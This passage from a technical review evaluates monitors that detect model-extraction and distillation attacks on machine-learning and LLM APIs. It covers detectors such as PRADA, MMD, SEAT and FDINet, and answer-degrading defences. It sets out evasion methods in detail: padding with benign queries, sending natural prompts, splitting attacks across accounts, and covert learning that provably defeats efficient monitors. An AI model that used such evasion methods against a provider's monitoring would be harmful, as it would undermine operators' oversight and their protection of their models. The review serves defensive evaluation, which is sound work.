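where $|D|$ is the number of queried nodes, $\delta$ is the smallest number of neighbours that any of them has, and $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph.

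This bound is wrong. In the original eight-node graph, queries about nodes 5 and 6 cover nodes 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, or 62.5% of the graph. Node 6 has one neighbour, so the formula gives a maximum of 2 × 1/8 = 25%. An upper limit has to use the largest number of neighbours, $\Delta$, instead of the smallest. Each query covers at most $\Delta + 1$ nodes, so $\beta$ can't exceed $|D|(\Delta + 1)/n$.

ATOM's TPR and FPR depend on how attackers' queries differ from customers', so even a correct bound on coverage would give no information about either rate. The theorems assume this difference, with legitimate users trying to cover the graph efficiently and attackers seeking valuable nodes while keeping their coverage low.

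Another theorem gives a condition under which "second-order differences" matter more than first-order ones. A second-order difference is a change in the rate of change, such as $h_t - 2h_{t-1} + h_{t-2}$, but ATOM computes $h_t - h_{t-1}$, a first-order difference, and calls it second-order. Replacing the modified GRU with a standard one lowered F1 by 4 to 8 points. This drop supports using changes between queries but doesn't test the theorem.

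### A monitor with the opposite assumption

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) protects inductive services and assumes that attackers cover more of the graph than customers do. The owner divides the training graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with more links inside the group than outside it, and calculates the average embedding of each community. The server assigns every query to the community with the nearest average and records $\tau$, the share of communities that the account has covered so far.

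ADAGE has no alarm. When the service returns class probabilities, the server swaps the winning class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, and does so more often as coverage grows. The probability of a swap is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(1 - 2\tau)}}$$

An account that has covered 10% of the communities gets a swap in 0.03% of answers. The rate is 1.8% at 30% coverage, 50% at 50% and 98% at 70%. The graph needs many communities for this to work, because with only two, a customer's first query would cover half of them.

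On ACM, a graph of 3,025 research papers, surrogates trained on about 226 queries reached 85–88% accuracy without the defence and 30–37% with it. Customers who stayed within one community got answers at most about 4 points less accurate than the victim's. An attacker who knew the communities and chose queries mostly from one of them did better than an attacker who didn't know them. When the service returned embeddings, the first attacker's surrogate reached 55.2% accuracy and the second's reached 32.0%, compared with 87.3% without the defence.

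The evidence that customers stay within a few communities is weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that people use recommendation and fraud-detection services this way, and report that accuracy stayed high for simulated customers who covered up to five communities. But $\tau$ never falls, so a customer who checks a whole payment network every month would soon receive mostly wrong answers, and a less active customer could reach that point after a few years. ADAGE also tracks each account separately, so an attacker could spread queries over several accounts. Xu and colleagues propose identity checks and extra costs to counter this. A service that returns embeddings can also transform them differently for each account, which makes them harder to combine.

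ATOM and ADAGE disagree about who covers more of a graph, and both can be right only if the answer varies between services. Real query logs could show which is right for a given service, but neither study used any. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues doesn't settle the question because its twelve defences include neither method.

### The test a provider should demand

A provider should ask for results on its own graph, with its own customers as the benign cases. The test should meet six conditions:

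1. **Real customers.** The benign cases are complete account histories in their original order, including customers who check the whole graph. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent accounts without a false alarm.
2. **Unfamiliar attacks.** At least one method of choosing nodes is absent from training. A detector trained on AGE and GRAIN could face IGP, random nodes, and the cluster method by Podhajski and colleagues.
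3. **Equal lengths.** Attackers and customers have sent the same number of queries when the detector judges them. The results also include a rule that only counts queries, applied to the accounts at their full lengths.
4. **Calibrated rivals.** PRADA and VarDetect get thresholds from the same benign accounts and can raise an alarm in either direction. The comparison uses the TPR of each detector at the same FPR.
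5. **Changed conditions.** The test includes a later version of the graph, since new edges can change core values and communities, and attacks split among several accounts.
6. **Fidelity at the alarm.** The tester stops each attack at its first alarm and measures the copy. If its fidelity is already 85% and the full attack would have reached 87%, the alarm has saved two points.

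## Testing a detector against queries that look ordinary

A detector is most likely to fail when the attacker's queries could have come from customers. The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* includes such a case. It tests MMD, PRADA and SEAT on two attacks against language models, each with a budget of 1,000 queries.

One attack, SeqKD, takes its prompts from a fixed pool. Real chatbot conversations from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection make up 80% of the pool, and the rest are questions from eleven public datasets on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The other attack, QEDKS, starts with three seed questions, then sends the victim 498 questions written from templates and 499 follow-ups to its answers. The detectors use sentence embeddings and evaluate queries in batches of 50.

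| Attack | Detector | Attack batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | MMD | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| SeqKD | PRADA | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| SeqKD | SEAT | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| QEDKS | MMD | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| QEDKS | PRADA | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| QEDKS | SEAT | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

PRADA's failure on QEDKS may come from its alarm rule. In the benchmark, SEAT used a two-sided rule, but PRADA raised an alarm only for unusually high scores. PRADA did considerably better with a two-sided rule in the June 2026 MMD study.

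### What four benign batches can show

PRADA's false positive rate of 25% comes from one false alarm in four benign batches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.6% and 81%. The perfect scores of MMD and SEAT are just as uncertain, since a detector that flags half of all benign batches would still flag none of four about 6% of the time.

PRADA's threshold is also based on little data. It is the 95th percentile of the scores from 16 benign batches, which falls between the highest and second-highest scores. A new benign batch has a 1 in 17 chance of exceeding the highest score and a 2 in 17 chance of exceeding the second-highest, so we should expect a false positive rate of 6–12% instead of 5%. A test on four benign batches would then produce at least one false alarm 20–37% of the time.

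The results on attack batches are more certain. If the batches were independent, we could be 95% confident that MMD's true positive rate is above 86% on QEDKS and below 14% on SeqKD.

### Where the benign queries came from

How to interpret the SeqKD result depends on the source of the benign queries, which the paper doesn't name. If they came from the attack's own pool, both kinds of batch had the same distribution and no detector could have told them apart. Counting the 20 SeqKD batches as benign would then give PRADA 2 false alarms in 24 batches, SEAT 1 and MMD none, which is roughly what their thresholds should produce. But benign queries from another collection of chats could have given the same numbers, so these results don't show which source the paper used.

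Even if the detector was bound to fail in this test, SeqKD might be easier to detect on a real service. One fifth of its queries are exam-style questions, which customers of a general chatbot probably send less often. Suppose the other four fifths match customers' queries perfectly, and the exam-style questions differ from customers' queries as much as the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested in June did. SeqKD would then look like an attack with an attacker fraction $\rho$ of 20%.

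The June study showed that detection rises with $\rho^2 n$, where $n$ is the window length. With $\rho = 0.2$, this value is 2 for a batch of 50 queries and 40 for all 1,000 queries together. MMD caught few windows at a value of 1 and over 90% at 15, so the same detector could miss most batches of 50 and still catch the account when it tests all the queries together. The benchmark didn't try longer windows, and an attacker could leave out the exam-style questions.

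### What the missed attack gained

Failing to detect an attack does little harm if the attack produces a poor copy. In the benchmark's defence experiments, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the victim on 508 multiple-choice questions | Similarity of open-ended answers | Average accuracy on six tests |
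|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 27.8% | not reported | not reported |
| After SeqKD | 25.2% | −0.019 | 57.6% |
| After QEDKS | 46.7% | 0.142 | 63.3% |

The similarity measure, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. It is 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. The attack that escaped detection copied almost nothing by both measures of fidelity, while the attack that MMD and SEAT caught copied much more.

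The benchmark's other pair of models, from the Llama family, gave a different result. SeqKD reached a similarity of 0.337 and an accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 0.349 and 59.1% for QEDKS, so using natural prompts barely weakened the attack. However, SeqKD did about as well with 100 queries as with 1,000, which suggests that much of this surrogate's ability came from its earlier training. The benchmark doesn't report the surrogate's scores before the attack.

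### Hiding unusual queries among ordinary ones

An attacker whose queries look unusual can pad them with harmless ones. Juuti and colleagues estimate that evading PRADA this way takes three to ten extra queries for each useful one.

To test FDINet, Yao and colleagues raised the share of benign images in steps of ten percentage points until the vote over 50 queries was benign. The table gives the total number of queries required for each task, as a multiple of the original 50,000.

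| Victim's task | Public photographs (Knockoff Nets) | Most expensive of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Traffic signs | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Faces | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Knockoff Nets needed the least padding to hide on all four tasks, though only by a small margin on traffic signs. Its natural photographs probably need less padding because FDINet labels fewer of them malicious.

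Even these figures overstate how much the padding burdens an attacker, because they treat it as waste. The victim model's outputs on the benign images are also excellent training data. On CIFAR10, the padding for Knockoff Nets came to 77,732 images, more than the 50,000 in CIFAR10's entire training set. An attacker with that many suitable images wouldn't need the public photographs. The semi-supervised attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed the victim's outputs on only 250 such images.

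Padding also gives the detector more windows to test. At an attacker fraction of 5%, an attacker needs 20,000 queries to get 1,000 useful answers, which fills 13 windows of 1,500. In the two hardest cases of the June study, MMD flagged only 4% of windows at that fraction. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 13 would be 41%. An honest customer who sent as many queries would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm, given MMD's average FPR of 0.3%.

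### Choosing queries that resemble benign traffic

An attacker can select queries that the detector is less likely to flag, instead of adding more queries. Liu and colleagues tested this with MeaeQ, an attack that picks passages from Wikipedia, against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared the original attack with two variants. One penalised selections that raised the MMD score, and the other favoured queries close to the region that the detector classifies as benign.

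| Attack | TPR at 5% attacker fraction | TPR at 10% or more | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| With MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to benign region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The penalty made the surrogate much less accurate and gained the attacker little. Guessing gives about 50% on this task, so the surrogate's lead over guessing fell from 26 points to 17. If each detection rate comes from 50 windows, as in the rest of the study, the TPRs of 84% and 70% correspond to 42 and 35 detected windows, a difference that could be due to chance. The original attack also had an average TPR of 94.7% over three random seeds in the main experiment, so results vary between runs by nearly as much as the supposed effect of the penalty.

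The test covers one task and two ways of choosing queries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could paraphrase queries or choose them from a larger pool.

### Attackers who already have natural data

The MeaeQ attacker had to find Wikipedia passages that resemble film reviews. Few passages do, so selecting them probably made the surrogate's training data less varied. An attacker with real film reviews, which are easy to find online, doesn't face this trade-off, because the queries that look most ordinary are also the most useful for training the surrogate on the task.

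In the June study, MMD reliably caught template questions. Both these and the benign queries in that test were SQuAD questions, so MMD was probably detecting the template.

An attacker may not need the template. In the Llama experiments of *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Model Leeching put prompts from the pool into templates, while SeqKD sent such prompts unchanged. Both surrogates had an average accuracy of 61.1%, and SeqKD's answers were much more similar to the victim's (0.337 against 0.073). The attacks also trained their surrogates differently, so this isn't a clean test of the template, but the results give no sign that an attacker loses anything by dropping it.

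The measurements of how much evading detection hinders an attacker therefore apply only to attackers who start with unsuitable queries. An attacker with suitable natural data may not be hindered at all.

### Splitting an attack among accounts

A detector that judges each account separately loses power when the attacker splits the queries across several accounts. In the earlier example, a batch of 100 queries gave a TPR of 91% at an FPR of 5%. If ten accounts send ten queries each, the TPR per account falls to 24%. Two or three of the ten would raise an alarm, but so would about 50 of every 1,000 honest customers. The owner could restore the TPR to 91% by pooling the ten accounts' queries, but would first have to know which accounts to pool.

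Fixed windows make it even easier to split queries across accounts. If a detector needs 50 queries per account, an attacker can spread 1,000 queries over 21 accounts without filling a window. Liu and colleagues cite SEAT as requiring 3.8 to 16 times more accounts from attackers who adapt to it.

FDINet tries to find accounts that belong together. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack lie at similar distances from FDINet's anchor images. To compare accounts $u$ and $v$, they use a t-test:

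$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_u - \bar{x}_v}{s_p \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_u} + \frac{1}{n_v}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_u$ and $\bar{x}_v$ are the accounts' average distances, $n_u$ and $n_v$ are their numbers of queries, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the test finds no significant difference ($p > 0.05$), FDINet classifies the accounts as colluding. In simulations with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 were colluding, this method was over 91% accurate for all six attacks.

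The rule treats two accounts as colluding when a t-test finds no difference between them, but the test can fail to find a difference either because the accounts are alike or because it has too little data. The fewer queries each account sends, the more often unrelated accounts will appear to be colluding. The simulation avoided this problem by giving every account 50,000 queries, as many as an entire attack used in the other FDINet experiments. If an attacker divided 50,000 queries among 1,000 accounts, the test would have only 50 queries from each account to compare.

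The 91% accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. One hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs, and 20 colluding accounts form 190 of them. If the figure covers all pairs, a rule that never reported collusion would do better, at 96.2%. The formula in the paper seems to count only pairs of colluding accounts. If so, a rule that always reported collusion would score 100%, and the figure would not measure false accusations.

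FDINet compares accounts with each other only after removing those its usual detector classifies as benign, so it misses attackers whose queries look ordinary enough to pass the detector. Without this filter, the comparison would also match honest customers who send similar pictures. The comparison also did not reliably distinguish Knockoff Nets from another attack that drew on the same photographs, so a match may mean only that two accounts use the same source.

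### Protecting the answers instead

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that defences shouldn't assume that attackers send out-of-distribution queries. Large models now train on broad public data, and an attacker can collect similar data. Their defence doesn't try to identify attackers. The owner replaces the victim $f$ with a model $d$ that gives customers accurate answers but is hard to copy:

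$$\min_{d} \max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), d(x))\right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde{P}}\left[\mathcal{L}(s(x), d(x))\right]$$

$P$ is the training data, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same data after random cropping, flipping, distortion and color changes, which stands in for the attacker's queries. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much two models' outputs differ, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Training alternates between two steps. A simulated surrogate $s$ learns to imitate $d$ on the altered images. Then $d$ is trained to stay close to $f$ on the normal images while becoming harder for $s$ to imitate on the altered ones.

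The owner trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. In the experiments, copying worked best when the surrogate had the same architecture as the model it copied, so a mixture should be harder to imitate. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy.

| Victim's task | Attack | No defence | MISLEADER | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
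| CIFAR10 | generated images, full probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR10 | generated images, class only | 84.7% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | generated images, full probabilities | 58.7% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | generated images, class only | 72.6% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 53.0% | 28.8% | 34.7% |

MISLEADER classified 95.5% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the original model, so customers lost no accuracy. Every user gets the same answers, so there are no false alarms and an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts.

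But an attacker who sends the same kind of image as customers also gets accurate answers. The attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the winning classes, which are correct about 95% of the time. The defence was much less effective when the service returned only the class, which fits this concern. The two attacks with generated images differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

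The Knockoff Nets test comes closest to using natural queries, and in it the defence lowered the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR10 by 30 points. Cheng and colleagues say that the attacker's images came from a distribution similar to the training data, but they don't name the collection. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker's images were as ordinary as a customer's. They also measure only whether the top predicted class is correct, so a customer who relies on the probabilities could still be worse off.

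### A test for ordinary-looking queries

An owner can find out whether a detector needs more data or has nothing to detect:

1. Divide real customers into two random groups and call one of them the attacker. The detector should flag both groups at the same rate. This is the test that the benchmark may have run by accident, and it is useful as a control.
2. Run an attack that sends natural prompts without templates, from a named source that differs from the source of the benign queries.
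3. Judge the same attack in windows of 50 queries, 500 queries and the whole budget. If the TPR rises with length, the short windows were the problem. If it stays near the FPR, longer windows are unlikely to help.
4. Keep the total budget fixed and split the attack among 1, 10 and 100 accounts.
5. Hold out at least 300 independent benign windows, enough to show an FPR below 1% if none of them raises an alarm.
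6. Measure the copy at the first alarm, as for graph detectors, and compare it with the same model before the attack.

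## What theory says a query monitor can guarantee

When a detector misses an attack, either a better detector could have caught it or the queries held too little evidence for any detector. We can use a simple inequality to tell which is true if we know how far apart the distributions of benign and attack queries are. Experiments can't settle the question, because someone might always build a better detector.

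### The most any test can achieve

Let $P_b$ be the distribution of benign queries and $P_a$ the distribution of the attacker's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_a, P_b) = \max_A |P_a(A) - P_b(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An alarm rule for single queries amounts to choosing a set $A$ of inputs to flag. Its TPR is then $P_a(A)$ and its FPR is $P_b(A)$, so for any rule

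$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_a, P_b)$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies the same inequality to privacy attacks and relates it to the plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. For the best possible detector, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the two rates across all thresholds.

Suppose 50% of the photographs that customers send to a bird classifier show robins, 30% show crows and 20% show finches, while the attacker's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Flagging every finch gives a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%. The gap of 0.1 equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, so no rule that judges photographs one at a time can have a wider gap.

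The inequality also lets any detector's results set a lower bound on the distance. When Atli and colleagues sent ImageNet photographs to a classifier of everyday objects, a detector using the highest class probability caught 87% of them at an FPR of 44%. The distance was therefore at least 0.43, the difference between the two rates, even though no single-query filter was usable. A distance that large helps explain how HODA could catch nearly all such attackers after 100 queries.

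### From one query to a window

Two further rules extend the limit to traffic windows, and *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) states both. The distance between two samples of $n$ independent queries is at most $n$ times the distance between single queries. Diluting the attack to an attacker fraction of $\rho$ multiplies the single-query distance by $\rho$. Together they give

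$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le n \rho \, \mathrm{TV}(P_a, P_b)$$

For a window of 50 queries, an attacker fraction of 5% and a distance of 0.1, a detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. So a detector with an FPR of 5% can't have a TPR above 30%.

We can see why by generating a mixed window and a benign window side by side. With a distance of 0.1, we can pair the attacker's queries with benign ones so that nine pairs in ten are identical. A query in the mixed window therefore differs from its partner with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The chance that at least one of the 50 differs is $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or 22%. Otherwise the two windows are identical, so no detector can tell them apart.

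Detectors can reach this limit only in special cases. If one attack query in ten were of a kind that customers never send, and the rest were ordinary, an alarm on that kind would catch 22% of windows with no false alarms. In the bird example, customers also send photographs of finches, which make up 20.5% of the mixed traffic instead of 20%. I calculate, using a normal approximation, that the best test on 50 photographs would have a detection rate only about 4 percentage points above its FPR. A 25-point difference would require about 2,300 photographs.

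*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the distance between whole samples that is accurate to within a constant factor. Multiplying the single-query distance by the number of queries, $n$, gives only an upper bound. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that reliable detection needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ samples, where $\delta$ is the distance for one sample. In the mixed window $\delta$ is 0.005, so detection needs tens of thousands of queries. This scaling agrees with the earlier finding for MMD, where halving the attacker fraction quadrupled the necessary window.

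### Splitting the attack and sending ordinary queries

The product $n\rho$ is the average number of attack queries in a window, so an attacker can lower the limit by sending fewer attack queries from each account. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries at a distance of 0.01 from benign ones, and the owner judges each account separately at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Accounts | Attack queries per account | Highest possible TPR per account |
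|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 20 | 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% |

Pooling the accounts would restore the limit in the first row. Adding benign queries to an account doesn't change the limit, because the number of attack queries stays the same. But it makes detection harder in practice, because the attack queries are mixed with more ordinary variation.

If the attacker draws independent queries from the benign distribution, the distance is zero and a monitor's TPR equals its FPR for windows of any length. A small distance hides a short attack almost as well. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR10 model with 250 queries. If such queries were at a distance of 0.001 from customers' queries, no monitor's TPR could exceed its FPR by more than 25 percentage points.

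This analysis assumes a single benign distribution, but customers differ. An owner who promises every customer an FPR of at most 1% has to apply the inequality to each of them, and the customer whose queries most resemble the attacker's limits the detection rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* describes a similar problem in detecting AI-written essays, where the detector lacks information about each student's writing style. The makers of those detectors can at least collect samples of AI text, but the owner of a query monitor may know neither the customer's distribution nor the attacker's.

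### The price of looking ordinary

An attacker who sends ordinary queries may escape detection but learn less from each answer. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) studied this tradeoff in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* by treating extraction as active learning. They focused on query synthesis, where the learner can invent any input, and observed that every such learning algorithm is also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries.

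If a model approves a loan when a score between 0 and 1 exceeds a secret threshold, an attacker can locate the threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries by starting at 0.5 and halving the remaining interval each time. With random scores, the same precision would take on the order of 1,000 queries. In general, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen queries or $1/\varepsilon$ random ones. For a linear classifier with $d$ features, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

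The chosen queries cluster near the threshold, where a monitor might notice them. If a monitor forced the attacker to go back to random scores, the attack would need about 100 times as many queries. Whether that matters depends on the price of each query. In one test, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier with 64 features using 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents on Amazon's service. A hundred times as many would cost nine dollars.

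They found a similar pattern with a defence that randomises answers according to the query. It stopped the best query-synthesis algorithms they tried, but an algorithm that learned from random queries still recovered the model. Altering everyone's answers can also harm customers as much as the attacker. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) analyses a server that can't tell its users apart and gives random answers in one region of the input space. Under its assumptions, the customers' loss of accuracy equals the attacker's expected loss.

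An attacker extracting a complex model may lose little by not choosing its queries strategically. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that access to data like the victim's matters more than the strategy for choosing queries. The graph attack CEGA likewise gained only 2 to 5 points of fidelity by choosing which nodes to query instead of picking them at random.

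### When ordinary examples teach too little

Monitoring offers much stronger protection if nobody can learn the model efficiently from ordinary examples. A standard example is a parity function, where a secret string of bits selects some positions in the input, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. The secret 101 selects the first and third positions, so the input 110 gives 1 and 111 gives 0.

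If the answers are exact, a learner can find an $n$-bit secret from roughly $n$ random examples by solving linear equations. If the server flips some answers at random, the equations contradict each other, and researchers know of no efficient solution. The assumption that none exists is called learning parity with noise (LPN). A learner who can choose inputs can still recover the secret efficiently by asking about each position repeatedly and taking the majority answer.

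Karchmer (2022), in *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, built a general theory of observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

A defence with both properties can provably protect a model that is hard to learn from ordinary examples. It limits every client to queries that reveal no more about the model than ordinary examples do, so a client who copied the model would have found an efficient way to learn it from such examples. The guarantee requires that typical models of the kind the owner deploys are hard to learn, not just a few exceptional ones.

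This argument probably applies to few deployed classifiers. If the owner trained the victim on labelled examples, then examples are enough to learn something like it. An attacker may lack the data or money to do the same, but that is a practical obstacle, not a mathematical one. The argument fits better when a model contains something that didn't come from examples, such as a secret rule an expert wrote by hand.

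### Karchmer's theorem

The guarantee also depends on having a defence that is both complete and sound. Karchmer proved that, for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, no efficient observational defence can be sound and meet even a basic form of completeness, unless a strong version of the LPN assumption is false. Under that version, even some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time can't solve LPN. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, and "polynomial size" means that the number of questions in the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits.

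Researchers believe these trees are hard to learn from random examples, but have known since 1993 how to learn them efficiently with chosen queries. A monitor that forced clients to send only ordinary queries would therefore be especially valuable here.

The proof relies on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, introduced with the example of a biologist whose experiments are all public. The biologist wants to learn from the results without anyone else learning the same thing. A covert learner has to meet two conditions:

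- **Completeness.** The learner ends up with a good model of the unknown function. (This is a different property from the completeness of a defence.)
- **Privacy.** An efficient program with access only to random examples can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one.

Canetti and Karchmer's learner hides each intended query under a mask that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret used to make it. The learner uses the secret to extract useful information from the answers, while an observer would have to solve a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem to do the same. The technique is close to encryption, and Canetti and Karchmer show that a version of their parity learner also lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel.

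Karchmer's theorem follows directly from covert learning. A complete monitor must accept clients who send ordinary random inputs. If it flagged the covert learner noticeably more often than those clients, it would efficiently distinguish the learner's queries from random ones, which the LPN assumption rules out. The monitor therefore accepts the covert learner, who then copies the tree.

Unlike the total variation bound, this limit assumes the monitor has limited computing time. Covert queries may be far from benign ones in total variation, so a monitor with unlimited time might separate them, perhaps by trying every possible secret. That search is impractical for a 100-bit secret, which has about $10^{30}$ possible values. Knowing the victim model doesn't help the monitor either, because the privacy condition holds even against observers who have other information about the function.

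### How far the theorem reaches

Karchmer's theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a monitor will catch real attackers. PRADA can still catch an attacker who sends altered copies of earlier images, because that attacker isn't using covert learning.

The type of benign traffic also matters. Canetti and Karchmer's tree learner makes queries that look like uniformly random bit strings, which few customers send. Karchmer extended the method to some distributions in which the features are independent, but only for functions that depend on very few features, roughly ten out of 1,000. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so neither version's queries would pass for a customer's photographs.

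The theory also defines "efficient" loosely, as any running time that grows as a fixed power of the input size. With 100 input bits, an attack takes 10,000 steps if that power is two and ten billion if it is five, so an attack that meets the definition can still be too expensive to run against a commercial service.

The results therefore don't show that practical attacks on neural networks go undetected. Those attacks may not need covert learning. Anand, Caro and colleagues point out in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) that covert learning is meaningful only where random examples are not enough, because otherwise the learner can query at random. For most image and text classifiers, the total variation bound is probably the more relevant limit.

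Both limits concern the content of queries. An owner can also consider who pays for an account or which accounts share contact details, and neither limit applies to that evidence.

### Later theory

Anand and colleagues report that covert learning has produced few new algorithms since 2021, perhaps because the definition is demanding. They divide covert learning into two goals, hiding the function from an observer and hiding the learner's strategy. Only the second goal matters for a query monitor, since the owner already has the model.

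Their own methods need no hardness assumption, but most of them concern learners with remote access to quantum data. A non-quantum example shows how private information can replace the assumption. Suppose a learner wants a 100-bit parity secret and publicly requests 90 independent random examples, which leave $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible secrets. The learner uses private statistics about the function to identify the right one, while an eavesdropper has to guess. This hides the function but not the learner's strategy, so it doesn't directly help the learner evade a monitor.

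*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* analyses how the trade-off between detection and false alarms in similarity detectors, like the one by Chen and colleagues, depends on the features used for comparison. The analysis covers attacks that seek misclassified inputs, not extraction.

*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) gives the later result closest to multi-account attacks. Its learner splits queries among several servers and hides what it learns even if all but one of them combine their records. The method works for functions that are sums of a few parities. A monitor that judges each account separately is like servers that don't share their records, because each account's queries could look random even though together they reveal the model. This kind of hiding does not apply when the owner examines all the accounts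 together.

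## Acting on alarms in a live service

A provider that receives an alarm should usually check evidence from outside the queries, such as payment records, before deciding what to do, because most alarms may be false. In the earlier example with 10 attacks among 100,000 windows, even MMD raised 30 false alarms for every true one. Any automatic response would mostly affect honest customers, so the harm it does them matters as much as its effect on attackers.

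### What each response costs an honest customer

Blocking an account stops its queries at once, but a wrongly blocked firm may lose a product that depends on the model. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports a possible case from November 2026, when an anonymous writer on Hacker News claimed that Anthropic had accused the writer's firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said that the firm trains no models, and suspected that its automated regression benchmarks, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation. Such tests usually repeat the same prompts, as many attacks do. The writer published no evidence, and Anthropic had not commented by November 26.

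Slowing an account down does less harm. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch a 50,000-query attack to 50 days, but it would delay a customer with 50,000 documents to process just as long. An attacker who split the queries across 100 accounts would still finish in half a day.

An identity check requires most honest customers to spend some time and give up some privacy, and it excludes honest customers who can't supply the documents. It also makes each new account more expensive for an attacker, which neither a block nor a speed limit does.

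Degrading the answers, as Adaptive Misinformation does, is harder for the customer to notice. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommends that providers subtly alter the answers they return when they suspect distillation. The agencies warn that the companies they accuse run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer who trusts the provider may run no such checks, and could use the altered answers for months.

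The provider can also require a flagged user to perform a computation before it releases an answer, as Xie and colleagues suggested for SAME. A legitimate user flagged by mistake then loses only time and electricity.

### A puzzle that follows the information leaked

The defense in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) requires every user to solve a puzzle and makes the puzzle harder for users whose queries have revealed an unusual amount about the model.

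They measure what a query reveals with PATE, a method from research on privacy. The owner trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data, and the teachers vote on each query. PATE then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the vote counts. If $n_i$ teachers vote for class $i$, and $i^*$ is the class with the most votes, the chance that the noise changes the winner is at most

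$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls quickly toward 0 as its input grows. For the digit classifier, Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and noise with a $\sigma$ of 10. If 240 teachers see a 7 and ten see a 1, the chance that the noise changes the winning label is practically zero. If the vote is 130 to 120, the chance is 24%.

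The privacy cost of a query is low when the teachers agree, because the answer then depends little on any one part of the training data. It is high when they disagree, as they often do on unfamiliar images. The server adds up the costs for each user and sets the puzzle as follows:

1. The owner records how the total cost grows with the number of queries for legitimate users.
2. When a user sends a new batch, the server calculates the absolute difference $x$ between the user's total and the expected total.
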